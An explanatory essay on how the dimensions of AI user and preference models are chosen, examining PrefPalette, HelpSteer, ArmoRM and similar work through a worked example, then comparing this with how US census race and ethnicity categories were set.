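# Who decides the dimensions along which AI systems model their users

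## What a user model is and where its dimensions come from

A user model is whatever a computer system stores or computes about a person to predict or suit what that person wants. Online shops, search engines and AI assistants all keep user models, though the term is older than any of them. In *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, Kass and Finin (1989) adopted a definition by the computer scientists Wahlster and Kobsa, in which a user model contains "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user that may be relevant" to the system's behavior. Somebody or something has to decide what is relevant before the system can record anything.

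Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether she should take a better-paid job four hours away from her parents. The assistant might keep scores for her on named dimensions. A dimension is one respect in which a system compares people or answers. Marta might score 0.5 for liking brevity and 0.8 for respect for tradition, on scales from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (cares a great deal). The assistant might instead keep a free-text note, such as "Prefers short answers. Her parents expect her to stay nearby." Or it might keep a learned embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, beginning 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, that an algorithm has fitted to her past choices. The numbers in an embedding have no names, and an engineer can tell little from them except that users with similar lists tend to choose alike.

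Each format has drawbacks. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that embeddings dominate recommendation systems because they rank items well and efficiently, but that they compress a user's whole history into one list of numbers, where lasting preferences are hard to tell apart from noise. People can read and check a text profile, but training a language model to write a good one is harder, because there is often no single correct description of a person to train it on.

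User models written as free text are sometimes still built from predefined dimensions. For its user simulator, *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) first defines a schema of facts (age, gender, location, goals) and personal characteristics (language style and the "Big Five" personality traits of psychology), then rewrites the entries as a narrative. The profiles in the *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) mix the formats openly, combining fixed categories, each with an "NA" for unknown values, with open-text attributes and a written summary.

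### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry formula

Much of what AI developers know about people's wishes comes from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with the chosen one marked. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember, kept 821 such judgments from 87 participants, who compared two answers side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but this inconsistency is a good reason to predict choices as probabilities.

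A preference model is a model trained to predict which of two options a person or group will prefer. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(u(a) − u(b))

Here u(a) is a score for answer a, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The technique in its title, RLHF for short, trains a language model to produce answers that a preference model scores highly. Developers train the preference model itself by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the answers that people chose.

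The most common version uses one u for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. The shared score lands in between and suits neither. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the other 49%.

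The usual remedy is to make u depend on the person, by writing it as a weighted sum over dimensions:

u(a) = c₁r₁(a) + c₂r₂(a) + …

Each r is a rating of how much the answer shows one dimension, and each c is a coefficient for how strongly this person responds to that dimension. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction, with the person's stance on each dimension running from −1 (against) to 1 (in favor).

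Marta's question makes a small worked case. Answer a is a brisk list of career advantages, which rates 0.9 on brevity and 0.2 on respect for tradition. Answer b is longer and takes seriously what she may owe her parents; it rates 0.4 and 0.8. Let her coefficients be 1 for brevity and 2 for tradition. Then:

u(a) = 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3

u(b) = 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.0

P(a preferred to b) = σ(−0.7) ≈ 0.33

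The model predicts that Marta will choose b about two times in three.

### Three decisions behind one prediction

Marta's coefficient of 2 for tradition bundles together decisions that are easy to confuse. Somebody decided that respect for tradition would be a dimension at all. Some procedure then scored Marta at 0.8 on it. And some rule set how much that score counts, here 2.5 per unit, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Each decision can go wrong while the other two stay sound:

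| What goes wrong | Coefficient for tradition | P(a preferred to b) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 33% |
| Marta's score is 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 0.5 | 55% |
| The score counts 0.5 per unit instead of 2.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| The dimension does not exist | none | 62% |

The three failures look the same to Marta, who gets the career list each time, but they need different repairs. More evidence about her can correct a bad score or a bad weight, but it can't correct a missing dimension and may make the model's predictions worse. If brevity is the only dimension and Marta keeps choosing answers like b two times in three, the brevity coefficient that best fits her choices is −1.4, which amounts to a record that she dislikes short answers. Given a short and a long answer that are equally respectful of tradition, she would choose the short one 62% of the time, but the model gives the long one a 67%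 chance.

Much technical work concerns scoring and weighting. On scoring, *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that describe each individual, systems that assign people to a group or "persona", and systems that follow the preferences of the general public. Describing individuals is the most precise, but it needs enough data on each one. On weighting, Guan and colleagues note that a person may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and empathy in a casual one, yet most studies hold the person's stances constant because the alternative is complicated to build. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses weights that cannot be negative and must add up to one, so a user can ignore a dimension but can't count it against an answer.

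Many systems merge score and weight into a single number per person and dimension. In *FaST* (2025), for example, software first discovers a set of features, and the system then learns one weight per feature for each user. The dimensions still have to be chosen first. Guan and colleagues divide inferring a person's preferences into three steps: identifying the key dimensions, estimating the person's stance on them from each example, and combining the estimates. They say that defining the dimensions remains a significant challenge.

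### Who chooses the dimensions

An early user-modeling program shows how much depends on the list of dimensions. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, which recommended novels. Its dimensions, which Rich called facets, included piety, romance and tolerance of violence, and many were scored from −5 to +5. In a sample session, a man typed "unconventional" among the words that best described him, and Grundy replied that it did not recognize the word. It did recognize "jewish", from which it inferred liberal politics and an interest in God. When he turned down a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun, Grundy asked why. He answered that he was not interested in the relationship of man to God, and the program corrected its record. He could get a wrong score changed this way, but when the program lacked a word he had used, it could only invite him to try others.

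Rich was a researcher building a demonstration. Today the choice can fall to any of these:

- Researchers write a list before training begins, as the makers of the preference model PrefPalette did.
- A company draws up a schema that suits its business. The bank-scale profiling system in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) has seven demographic attributes, four psychographic-behavioral ones and eight life events, each with an "unknown" option, alongside free-text attributes.
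- The guidelines for annotators, the people who compare answers for pay, name the qualities to look for. Those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) told annotators to rate each answer on five given axes and then rank the pair.
- An algorithm searches people's choices for whatever numerical features predict them best, so that nobody has to name a criterion or even be aware of one.
- A language model picks out, in the course of a conversation, what to note about the person, as happens with ChatGPT's memory.
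- Users write their own descriptions or propose criteria, where the designers have left room for that.
- A public body fixes official categories, as a census office does on its form, and a system that reuses those categories inherits the choice.

These overlap in practice. The bank-scale system's schema came from an earlier customer segmentation framework, so some of its dimensions were chosen before its designers started work.

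The annotators' guidelines are probably the easiest of these to overlook, because the finished data look like a plain record of what people like. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against that reading and calls the data "judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure, and possible ambiguity". According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators can share the same values and still disagree about what "helpful" or "honest" means, and when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it on whichever dimension stands out. One remedy it recommends is to break a vague criterion into specific ones, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". That should make the judgments easier to compare, but it also gives whoever writes the guidelines more control over the dimensions. Guan and colleagues list the dimensions in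 the original HelpSteer dataset as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Marta's respect for tradition could enter such ratings only under one of these headings, most likely helpfulness.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that preference data collection often uses an external rubric. By contrast, the 3,603 annotators for its Community Alignment dataset, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to rely solely on their own opinions, which left the criteria to them. But annotators can only choose among the answers on offer, so if no answer gives weight to family duty, their choices can't show that anyone cares about it.

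### Why every user model leaves things out

No usable model could include everything that matters to everyone. Rich treated omission as part of the method. She argued that a stereotype is useful because it lists the significant characteristics of a group and leaves out the rest. Too many features can also cause a statistical problem. Barreto and colleagues learn a set of features from many people's choices, then fit only the weights for a newcomer. They warn that if the model has too many features, it may in effect split into a separate model for each rater instead of learning features that people share and that will therefore fit the newcomer too.

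The number of dimensions raises the same worry. AlignX, one of the datasets in the survey by Guan and colleagues, has 90. If Marta compares 30 pairs of answers, a model with 90 free coefficients can almost always reproduce her 30 choices perfectly, even if she made them by flipping a coin. Designers therefore need to add assumptions about which coefficient values are likely, or use fewer dimensions. This problem can be overcome. Barreto and colleagues got good predictions for new users from 30 comparisons, even with 128 learned features, but those users were simulated, and their tastes depended on only 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs.

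Some omissions also protect people. Marta may not want an assistant to score her piety, and Grundy would have served its sample user better if it had not linked "jewish" to an interest in God.

A gap in the list is therefore a fault only if the missing dimension matters for the task and someone is worse off without it, and a critic has to show both. Kass and Finin give the example of an attendant at a station's information booth who hears a question about the next train to the airport and infers that the traveler wants to catch it. That inference is a user model, and it works well without a dimension for family duty. An assistant that advises people on whether to leave home can have the same gap, but it will fail Marta and others who share her sense of obligation each time the subject comes up. Users who would have picked the career list anyway will notice nothing wrong.

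## Attributes that researchers fix in advance

Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington chose 19 attributes before training PrefPalette, a preference model that predicts which comments an online community will like. Nine are norms of style and manner: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humor and empathy. The other ten are basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

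Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, start from the view in decision-making research that people break an option into attributes and weigh each one according to the situation. They measure preference by votes on Reddit, where members of topic-based communities called subreddits vote comments up or down, because they want better evidence than annotators' judgments. If the question is what to watch to relax, for example, an annotator may favor the answer that recommends *Planet Earth* over the one that recommends *Love Island* because it looks more respectable.

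### How PrefPalette turns 19 words into a prediction

First, Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, rewrites 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits at five levels of an attribute, keeping the content the same. In one set about a neglected symptom, the most supportive version opens "omg i'm so glad you brought this up!!" and the least supportive is an angry rant. Five versions of a comment make ten pairs, so the researchers get 680,000 pairs per attribute without asking anyone to label them.

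Each of the 19 attributes has its own attribute predictor, a much smaller model that then learns to identify which version in a pair shows more of that attribute. The predictor uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with "more formal than", for example, replacing "preferred to".

The preference model itself reads a post and a comment and gives each attribute a share of its attention:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉))

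Here eᵢ is a relevance score that the model computes from the comment and the internal state of predictor i. The shares are all positive and add up to 1. The model mixes the 19 internal states in these proportions, adds the mixture to its own representation of the comment, and turns the result into a score u. It learns from pairs of comments in which one got more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) than the other. An attribute's importance in a community is its average share over that community's comments.

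These shares describe communities, so PrefPalette has no coefficient for Marta, only for the subreddits where she might post. The shares also have no sign, because they measure how much of an attribute's signal enters the prediction, while other parts of the model determine whether it helps or hurts. A community that loves sarcasm and one that punishes it could therefore both give sarcasm a large share. During training, the researchers switch the attribute signal off at random, eventually up to 80% of the time, so that the finished model can run without the predictors. Running it this way takes less compute but leaves no shares to inspect.

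### What the accuracy figures can show

In the main test, the model has to pick which of two comments got more net votes, so guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues report these averages over 45 randomly chosen subreddits:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with no training on the votes | 57.9% |
| Small model trained on the votes, using posts and comments | 80.9% |
| The same with time of posting, no attributes | 83.7% |
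| The same with 19 attribute scores added as text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette, ten Schwartz values only | 84.4% |
| PrefPalette, nine norms only | 84.5% |
| PrefPalette, all 19 attributes | 84.9% |

PrefPalette's headline result is a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The difference is 27 percentage points, measured against GPT-4o's score of 57.9%. Training on Reddit votes accounts for 23 of those points, adding the time of posting for 2.8, and adding the attributes for 1.2.

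The 1.2-point gain is probably real, since repeated training runs differ by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. On comments from January 2023, after the period the training data covers, the attributes add 1.3 points (69.3% against 68.0%). But the gain is a weak test of whether these are the right 19 attributes. The norms alone add 0.8 points and the values alone add 0.7, even though the two lists share no words. In r/destiny2, a subreddit about a video game, each half of the list does slightly better than the whole.

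The r/humor results, however, are some evidence that the content of the attributes matters. The norms, which include humor and sarcasm, raise accuracy there from 87.3% to 91.8%, while the values raise it only to 88.6%.

In the fourth row of the table, however, giving the model the 19 scores as plain text raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Most of the gain appears only when the model receives the predictors' internal states. These long lists of numbers may carry useful information about a comment, including information that has little to do with the attribute's name.

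A run with a substitute list would help settle the matter. If 19 attributes drawn at random from a dictionary also reached 84.9%, the extra machinery would explain the result. The paper and its appendices compare the two halves of the list with the whole but include no such control.

The checks on the attributes are limited too. Each predictor picks the right version in at least 98.4% of held-out pairs, but Llama 3 wrote those pairs, so the figure measures how well the small model matches Llama 3's version of attributes such as tradition and benevolence. Human annotators rated just three attributes, on 100 pairs of comments each, all from r/AskHistorians. Stimulation, which the model ranks as important there, had a correlation of 0.10 with the votes, while security and power, which it ranks as unimportant, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. The order is right, but with 100 pairs, a correlation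 of 0.10 or more in either direction would occur about one time in three if there were no relationship.

Li and colleagues call their list of attributes "by no means exhaustive" and acknowledge that people have not directly validated the learned dimensions. They note that votes can depend on things outside the list, such as factual correctness. They also warn that practitioners may treat the attributes as objective truths, when they are a model's approximations from biased data.

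### Where the 19 attributes came from

Li and colleagues call their method "attribute-agnostic", meaning that it would run with any list of attributes. Researchers can therefore choose the list freely, and its history shows how much of it anyone has justified.

Six of the nine norms appear in *ValueScope*, an earlier study that shares three authors with PrefPalette. Park, Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that GPT-4 was familiar with the top 5,000 subreddits and had it sort them into 30 topics. They then identified the prominent norms in each topic and consulted people who knew the subreddits. They kept politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humor, formality and verbosity, which they considered the most prevalent and relevant. They presented the list as a proof of concept and tested it on 13 subreddits about gender, politics, finance and science.

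The same study named optimism, empathy and confidence as dimensions still to explore. PrefPalette added empathy, directness and assertiveness. The paper cites general works on sociolinguistics for the norms as a group, but it gives no reason for adding these three or for leaving out optimism.

After naming an attribute, researchers still have to decide what it means. Park and colleagues took their definition of politeness from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who treat it as a way to limit the damage when doing something that threatens a person's public self-image, or "face". For supportiveness they chose toxicity as the opposite end of the scale, so a cool, factual reply falls in the middle and only a hostile one scores lowest. With a different opposite, such as indifference, the same comments would have ranked differently. Three graduate students who compared pairs of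 comments agreed only moderately, even with training and written definitions. Their kappa was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* builds on an older tradition that treats values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. It presents the ten values as orientations that people in all cultures recognize. Psychologists measure them by asking people about themselves. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) reproduces Schwartz's proposal for a cross-national opinion survey, which uses 21 items, two for most values and three for universalism.

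PrefPalette uses the questionnaire's names to describe Reddit comments rather than people. Its tradition attribute, for example, is Llama 3's rating of how traditional a comment is. Someone who scores high on tradition in the questionnaire may still upvote a joke about church picnics, so evidence that the questionnaire works doesn't show that the attribute does.

Schwartz (2012) reports that the original theory had inspired hundreds of studies, and refines it by drawing finer distinctions between values. The PrefPalette paper, published 13 years later, uses the original ten values. It justifies them as fundamental goals found across cultures, but does not explain why it uses them instead of the refined set.

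### Short lists of rated qualities

Earlier preference models used fewer attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) explained each attribute in *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They worried that models trained on preferences alone were learning to favor long answers. They hired about 200 annotators in the United States to rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four qualities they thought contributed to it.

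The researchers chose correctness and coherence because users need both to trust an answer to any task. They chose complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier work had found that people often prefer longer answers. They rejected creativity and humor, which an earlier dataset had used, because these are useful for writing stories but irrelevant to many tasks and could be harmful in formal business settings. They described this set of attributes as a foundation and "not exhaustive".

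Wang and colleagues also tested the list, which most designers don't do. Together the four qualities explain 73.0% of the variance in the helpfulness ratings, but correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness). Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points.

In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.94, while the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell to 0.06. These annotators mostly considered an answer helpful if it was correct. That makes sense for the original prompts, many of which asked for a summary of a text or for facts from it. Correctness would be of little use in judging how helpful an answer is to Marta's question about the job, since a list of career advantages and an answer about her parents can both be correct.

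Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took their list of attributes from existing data. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, they pooled ratings from eight datasets to train ArmoRM, a model that scores each answer on 19 qualities. A small network weights the scores based on the user's prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a math problem.

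Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers corrected each score r:

r′ = r − λ × (verbosity score)

ArmoRM's developers chose λ, the size of the verbosity correction, separately for each quality so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. On RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its main network. But the weights ArmoRM gives to the qualities depend only on the prompt, so two people who type the same question get the same weights even if they care about different things.

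These short lists are still in use. *ORBIT* (2026) tests a method for steering a language model's behavior by pushing answers toward two HelpSteer attributes, helpfulness and coherence, and away from a third, verbosity. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use only two dimensions, helpfulness and verbosity, and call this standard in current alignment work. They represent each user as a direction on a circle and define a "preference coverage gap" as the directions that the training data covers poorly. Their remedy needs no retraining and wins up to 69% of comparisons for these directions.

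It is an improvement for someone with unusual preferences about length. But the circle is meant to contain every possible user, so a missing dimension, such as Marta's sense of duty, can't appear as a gap in it. Mao and colleagues' theory allows more than two dimensions, but someone would still have to name them.

### Longer lists, and lists that vary by task

If one list is too narrow, designers can merge several. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, do this to make a language model's answers reflect several moral perspectives. They argue that a single framework, such as a fixed set of Western-centered values, would hide differences that matter. Their list has 31 entries:

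- Schwartz's ten values
- six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and long-term orientation
- seven moral theories, among them utilitarianism, Confucianism and the African philosophy of Ubuntu
- fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness, from research on AI safety
- face, karma, honor and spirituality, from studies of moral life outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies

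For each question, a classifier scores all 31 values for relevance and keeps the top six. A language model then writes one comment from the standpoint of each value, and researchers adjust the model's internal activity so that the comment expresses that value. A second model combines the comments.

Zheng and colleagues ran the kind of control that PrefPalette lacks, comparing the six selected values with six random ones and with Schwartz's ten. They measured the share of values relevant to a health scenario that the final answer covered. Averaged over six language models, coverage was 34.7% with random values, 36.3% with Schwartz's ten and 36.7% with the selected six. Schwartz's ten did better than the selected six in two of the models. The selected six had a clearer advantage over Schwartz's ten at matching the spread of opinion in surveys, where they did better in five models and tied in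 one. The choice of values therefore makes some difference, but a list three times as long as Schwartz's barely improved coverage.

One reason may be that the classifier seldom picks the additions from outside the West. In the coverage test, it ranked harmfulness first for 35% of scenarios, face for 0.06% and Ubuntu for none. Ubuntu reached the top six in 0.7% of scenarios, and karma in 15%. The scenarios were in English and concerned health, so perhaps Ubuntu was seldom relevant, or perhaps the classifier handles the word poorly. We can't tell which from these figures, but in either case a value can be on the list and still have almost no effect on the answers.

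Researchers who merge theories also have more to measure. *ValueFlow* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) places four frameworks in one numerical space: Schwartz's values, a theory of moral foundations, a list of duties and a list of rights. It uses them as "canonical coordinate systems" for describing what a text expresses.

When researchers asked several language models to rate how strongly a text supported or opposed one of Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10, the models disagreed about the sign 48% of the time. Asking the models to compare how strongly texts expressed the value cut this to 29% and brought the results closer to human labels. PrefPalette's predictors also learn from comparisons, which is a point in its favor. But even when everyone agrees on the word "tradition", the score still depends a good deal on which model assigns it.

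*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as PrefPalette, lets the relevant attributes change from one task to the next. It assumes a "very large but finite" set of attributes, of which only a few matter for a given question. Analogies may matter in an explanation of physics, while ethical context may not. A user's profile for one task consists of the relevant attributes, the user's preferred value on each, and weights that add up to 1. An answer gets a grade of at most 5 on each attribute for how well it suits the user, and its score is again a weighted sum, this time of those grades. Suppose that directness and attention to family duty are both relevant to Marta's question, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The career list earns grades of 4 and 1, for a total of 1.9. The longer answer earns 2 and 5, for a total of 4.1. If the system judges family duty irrelevant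 to a question about jobs, even though the larger set includes it, directness takes the whole weight and the career list wins by 4 to 2.

In this benchmark, a language model selects which attributes count as relevant. Li and colleagues checked its selections with three annotators on 20 scenarios, each with ten supposedly relevant attributes and ten irrelevant ones. Agreement among the annotators was moderate (kappa = 0.463), and the reported accuracy against their majority vote was 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

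The benchmark then tested whether 21 assistants could discover the preferences of simulated users by asking questions. The assistants asked 1.42 questions on average, though they had five turns. In 29.0% of cases, their personalized answers suited the user worse than a generic one. Language models simulated the users and did the grading, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real people. But for real people too, a bigger pool of attributes probably helps only if something reliably picks the right ones.

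### The case for a fixed vocabulary

Despite these weaknesses, a fixed list has the advantage that people can inspect it and correct what they find. Wang and colleagues give the example of a preference model that bases 40% of an answer's score on helpfulness and 60% on length. If the model reports the two parts separately, a developer can see the problem, which a single total would hide, and move all the weight to helpfulness.

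A fixed list also lets researchers compare people and groups. Park and colleagues used the same scales to follow users from r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and risky trades, into other finance communities. They found that people changed their manner considerably in r/stocks and much less in a spinoff of the original forum. Researchers would also need shared dimensions to check whether an assistant serves one group of users worse than another.

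Named attributes can also save data. Barreto and colleagues showed that learned features without names can work with few choices from each user, but a name also lets researchers use what a language model has already learned about the word. *PrefPalette* trained a predictor for formality without human labels because Llama 3 could already write formally. *ORBIT* likewise built its controls for helpfulness, coherence and conciseness from contrasting prompts, without using HelpSteer's ratings. This works best for words that the language model understands well, which may not include every value that matters to a minority.

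Perhaps the best argument for fixing attributes in advance is that outsiders can audit a published list. Anyone can read the 19 names in PrefPalette and object that factual accuracy is missing, or test whether the politeness predictor gives lower scores to a particular dialect. A learned embedding is harder to criticize this specifically. But naming the attributes does not make a model's inner workings more consistent. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tracks how a preference between two answers forms inside a model, layer by layer. In a model with a single score, the preference consistently formed about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, which has 19 named scores, it formed earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair.

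An auditor also has to check the list of attributes, because the weights alone can mislead. PrefPalette's weights always add up to 100%, whatever the list leaves out. Suppose a community cares about accuracy, verbosity and politeness, with relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If accuracy is removed from the list and the other scores stay the same, verbosity gets 73% and politeness 27%. Someone who saw only these new weights would conclude that the community cares mainly about verbosity.

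## Census categories: classification by official decision

PrefPalette's researchers could choose its 19 attributes without anyone's permission, but governments choose census categories under far more pressure because so much depends on them. An official category is one whose boundaries are set by an authority and then affect money, rights or statistics. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the standard for race and ethnicity categories across the federal government. *Improving the Collection of National Health Data* reports that this standard helps determine where billions of dollars go for education, health research and other programs. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, relies on census data to investigate voting rights complaints and win cases.

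States had practical reasons to classify people long before civil rights law. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott calls their aim "legibility". Officials can't easily tax, draft or assist a population they can't describe, so they describe it in simplified terms. One of his examples is the Philippines in 1849, where the Spanish governor ordered people to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue so that officials could keep better registers. Scott argues that a simplified description can reshape the people it describes when a state has the power to enforce it.

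### Four points of decision

Census officials decide how to turn people's sense of who they are into numbers in a table. They choose the question, the answer options, how to code written answers and how to lay out the table.

The US census has long asked about race and Hispanic origin in two separate questions, and whether to merge them has been the main dispute about the question itself. The wording matters too. Bentley and Jones (2017), two Census Bureau researchers, describe interviews with 40 Spanish speakers that included a version asking which *categorías* describe a person. Some thought the list was a social ranking. The Bureau's researchers also favored a note telling people they could report more than one group. But OMB (2024) reports that in later tests, noticeably fewer people gave more than one answer when the note was included, so OMB left it out.

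Officials then decide which options to print, in what order and with which examples. Members of the public who commented on the order preferred it to be alphabetical. That puts "American Indian or Alaska Native" first, and some officials feared hurried readers would see "American" and tick it. OMB left the order to each agency. Under each main category, OMB lists only the largest groups, because small samples give imprecise statistics and can expose people's identities. This reasoning is sound, but it means small groups rarely get a box of their own.

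Clerks and software turn what people write on the census form into codes. Under the Office of Management and Budget's 1997 rules, "Lebanese" counts as White. A change in coding can look like a change in the population. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the share of people recorded as "Some Other Race" together with another race rose by 733% between 2010 and 2020. It is unclear how much of this rise came from changes in the population and how much from a new questionnaire and new coding. *The Multiracial Complication* (2024), by the sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao, attributes most of the apparent boom in multiracial Americans to the coding.

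Published tables can still lose detail that the form recorded. Someone who may tick any of seven categories has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible answers, too many to publish for a small town, so a table may put everyone with more than one tick in a single row. According to OMB, in most civil rights reporting a Hispanic answer has overridden any answer about race. A man who ticks both Black and Hispanic then appears in the table only as Hispanic, and adding checkboxes to the form would not have prevented this. The 2024 standard directs agencies to stop treating categories unequally within a table.

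### From the 1790 census to "Hispanic"

The first US census, in 1790, had five categories: free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. These categories suited the government's purposes. Under the Constitution, each enslaved person counted as three-fifths of a person when House seats were divided among the states, and the government could use the number of free white males aged 16 and over to estimate how many men could work or fight.

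The census form added "mulatto" in 1850 and "quadroon" and "octoroon" in 1890. The 1890 instructions told census takers to write "black" for people with three-quarters or more "black blood", "mulatto" for three-eighths to five-eighths, "quadroon" for one-quarter, and "octoroon" for one-eighth or any trace. They went door to door and had to judge these fractions largely by eye.

The US census changed its racial labels so often that a woman with one black great-grandparent could appear as an octoroon in 1890, black in 1900, mulatto in 1910 and 1920, and Negro in 1930, when the instructions applied that word to anyone with any black ancestry. In *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), a comparison of the American and Brazilian censuses, the political scientist Melissa Nobles traces the mulatto category, introduced in 1850, to race theorists who hoped to show that black and white people were separate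 species and that their mixed descendants lived shorter lives. Nobles concludes that a census helps create the racial groups it appears only to count.

From 1960 the Census Bureau increasingly let households fill in the forms themselves. The government still set the racial categories, but people now chose which one to report. The recorded number of American Indians rose from about 520,000 in 1960 to about 1.4 million in 1980, which births alone can't explain.

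"Hispanic" became an official category in the same period. Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Miami had separate organizations and often different politics. *Making Hispanics* (2014), by the sociologist G. Cristina Mora, explains how activists, the Census Bureau and Spanish-language broadcasters came to promote one name for all three groups. Activists wanted national numbers to support their claims to federal money. The Bureau had been criticized for undercounting these communities and needed their cooperation. Broadcasters wanted a national audience to sell to advertisers. According to Mora, they kept the meaning vague, which let each use the word in its own way. Many people later adopted the name for themselves. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, in which people change in response to how others classify them.

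OMB issued its first standard in 1977, largely because agencies needed comparable data to enforce new civil rights laws. The standard listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and separately classified people as Hispanic or not Hispanic. "White" covered people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa.

The next version, OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two and let people select more than one race. Some multiracial families had campaigned instead for a single "multiracial" box, but that would not have recorded which backgrounds a person had. Others asked for an "Arab or Middle Eastern" category. As Bentley and Jones recall, people could not agree on who should belong to it, and OMB recommended more research.

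### When "other" becomes one of the largest groups

A residual category is the "other" box, for whatever a classification scheme does not name. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications ranging from the international list of causes of death to the racial registers of apartheid South Africa, and observed that every working scheme needs such a box. The box makes the scheme look complete, but it records little about the people or things in it except that they did not fit elsewhere. Its size is therefore useful evidence of how well the other categories fit.

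The Census Bureau intended "Some Other Race" to be a small category, yet by 2000 it was the third-largest race group. Most of the people in it were Hispanic and could not find a listed race that described them. In 2020, according to OMB, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic (more than 23 million people) either gave no race or fell under "Some Other Race" alone.

This evidence exists only because the census keeps the "Some Other Race" box, which Congress has required since 2005 on the decennial census and the American Community Survey, the Bureau's largest regular survey. Other federal forms generally may not include it. When the Bureau has to make its figures match data from those forms, it assigns a race to Latinos who skipped the question or chose "Some Other Race", and most of them are counted as White, according to *Building an Equitable Future Through Data Disaggregation*. An analyst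 who saw only the adjusted figures would find a larger White population and no sign that anything was wrong.

### The 2015 National Content Test

In 2015 the Census Bureau tested whether a different form would help people classify themselves better. It sent questionnaires to a national sample of about 1.2 million addresses, with extra households from smaller groups. *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity* (Jones and Bentley 2017) gives the response rate as 51.9%. Households received different versions of the form. Some had separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, others had a single combined question, and half had a "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) box. Interviewers later followed up on about 75,000 cases to find out how people preferred to identify.

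To decide who counted as Middle Eastern or North African (MENA), the researchers collected definitions of the region from 15 universities, agencies and other organizations. They included the 19 nationalities that appeared in more than half of the definitions and added 11 ethnic and regional terms, such as Kurdish and Arab. They also sampled groups that only some people regard as MENA, including Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese.

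Without the new box, about 85% of people who gave a MENA identity reported it under White. With the box, nearly 80% used it. The results for particular groups, from Bentley and Jones and from OMB, show how uneven the change was:

| Group | Without a MENA box | With a MENA box |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian | about 80% White | 85% MENA |
| Algerian | over 96% White | over 80% MENA |
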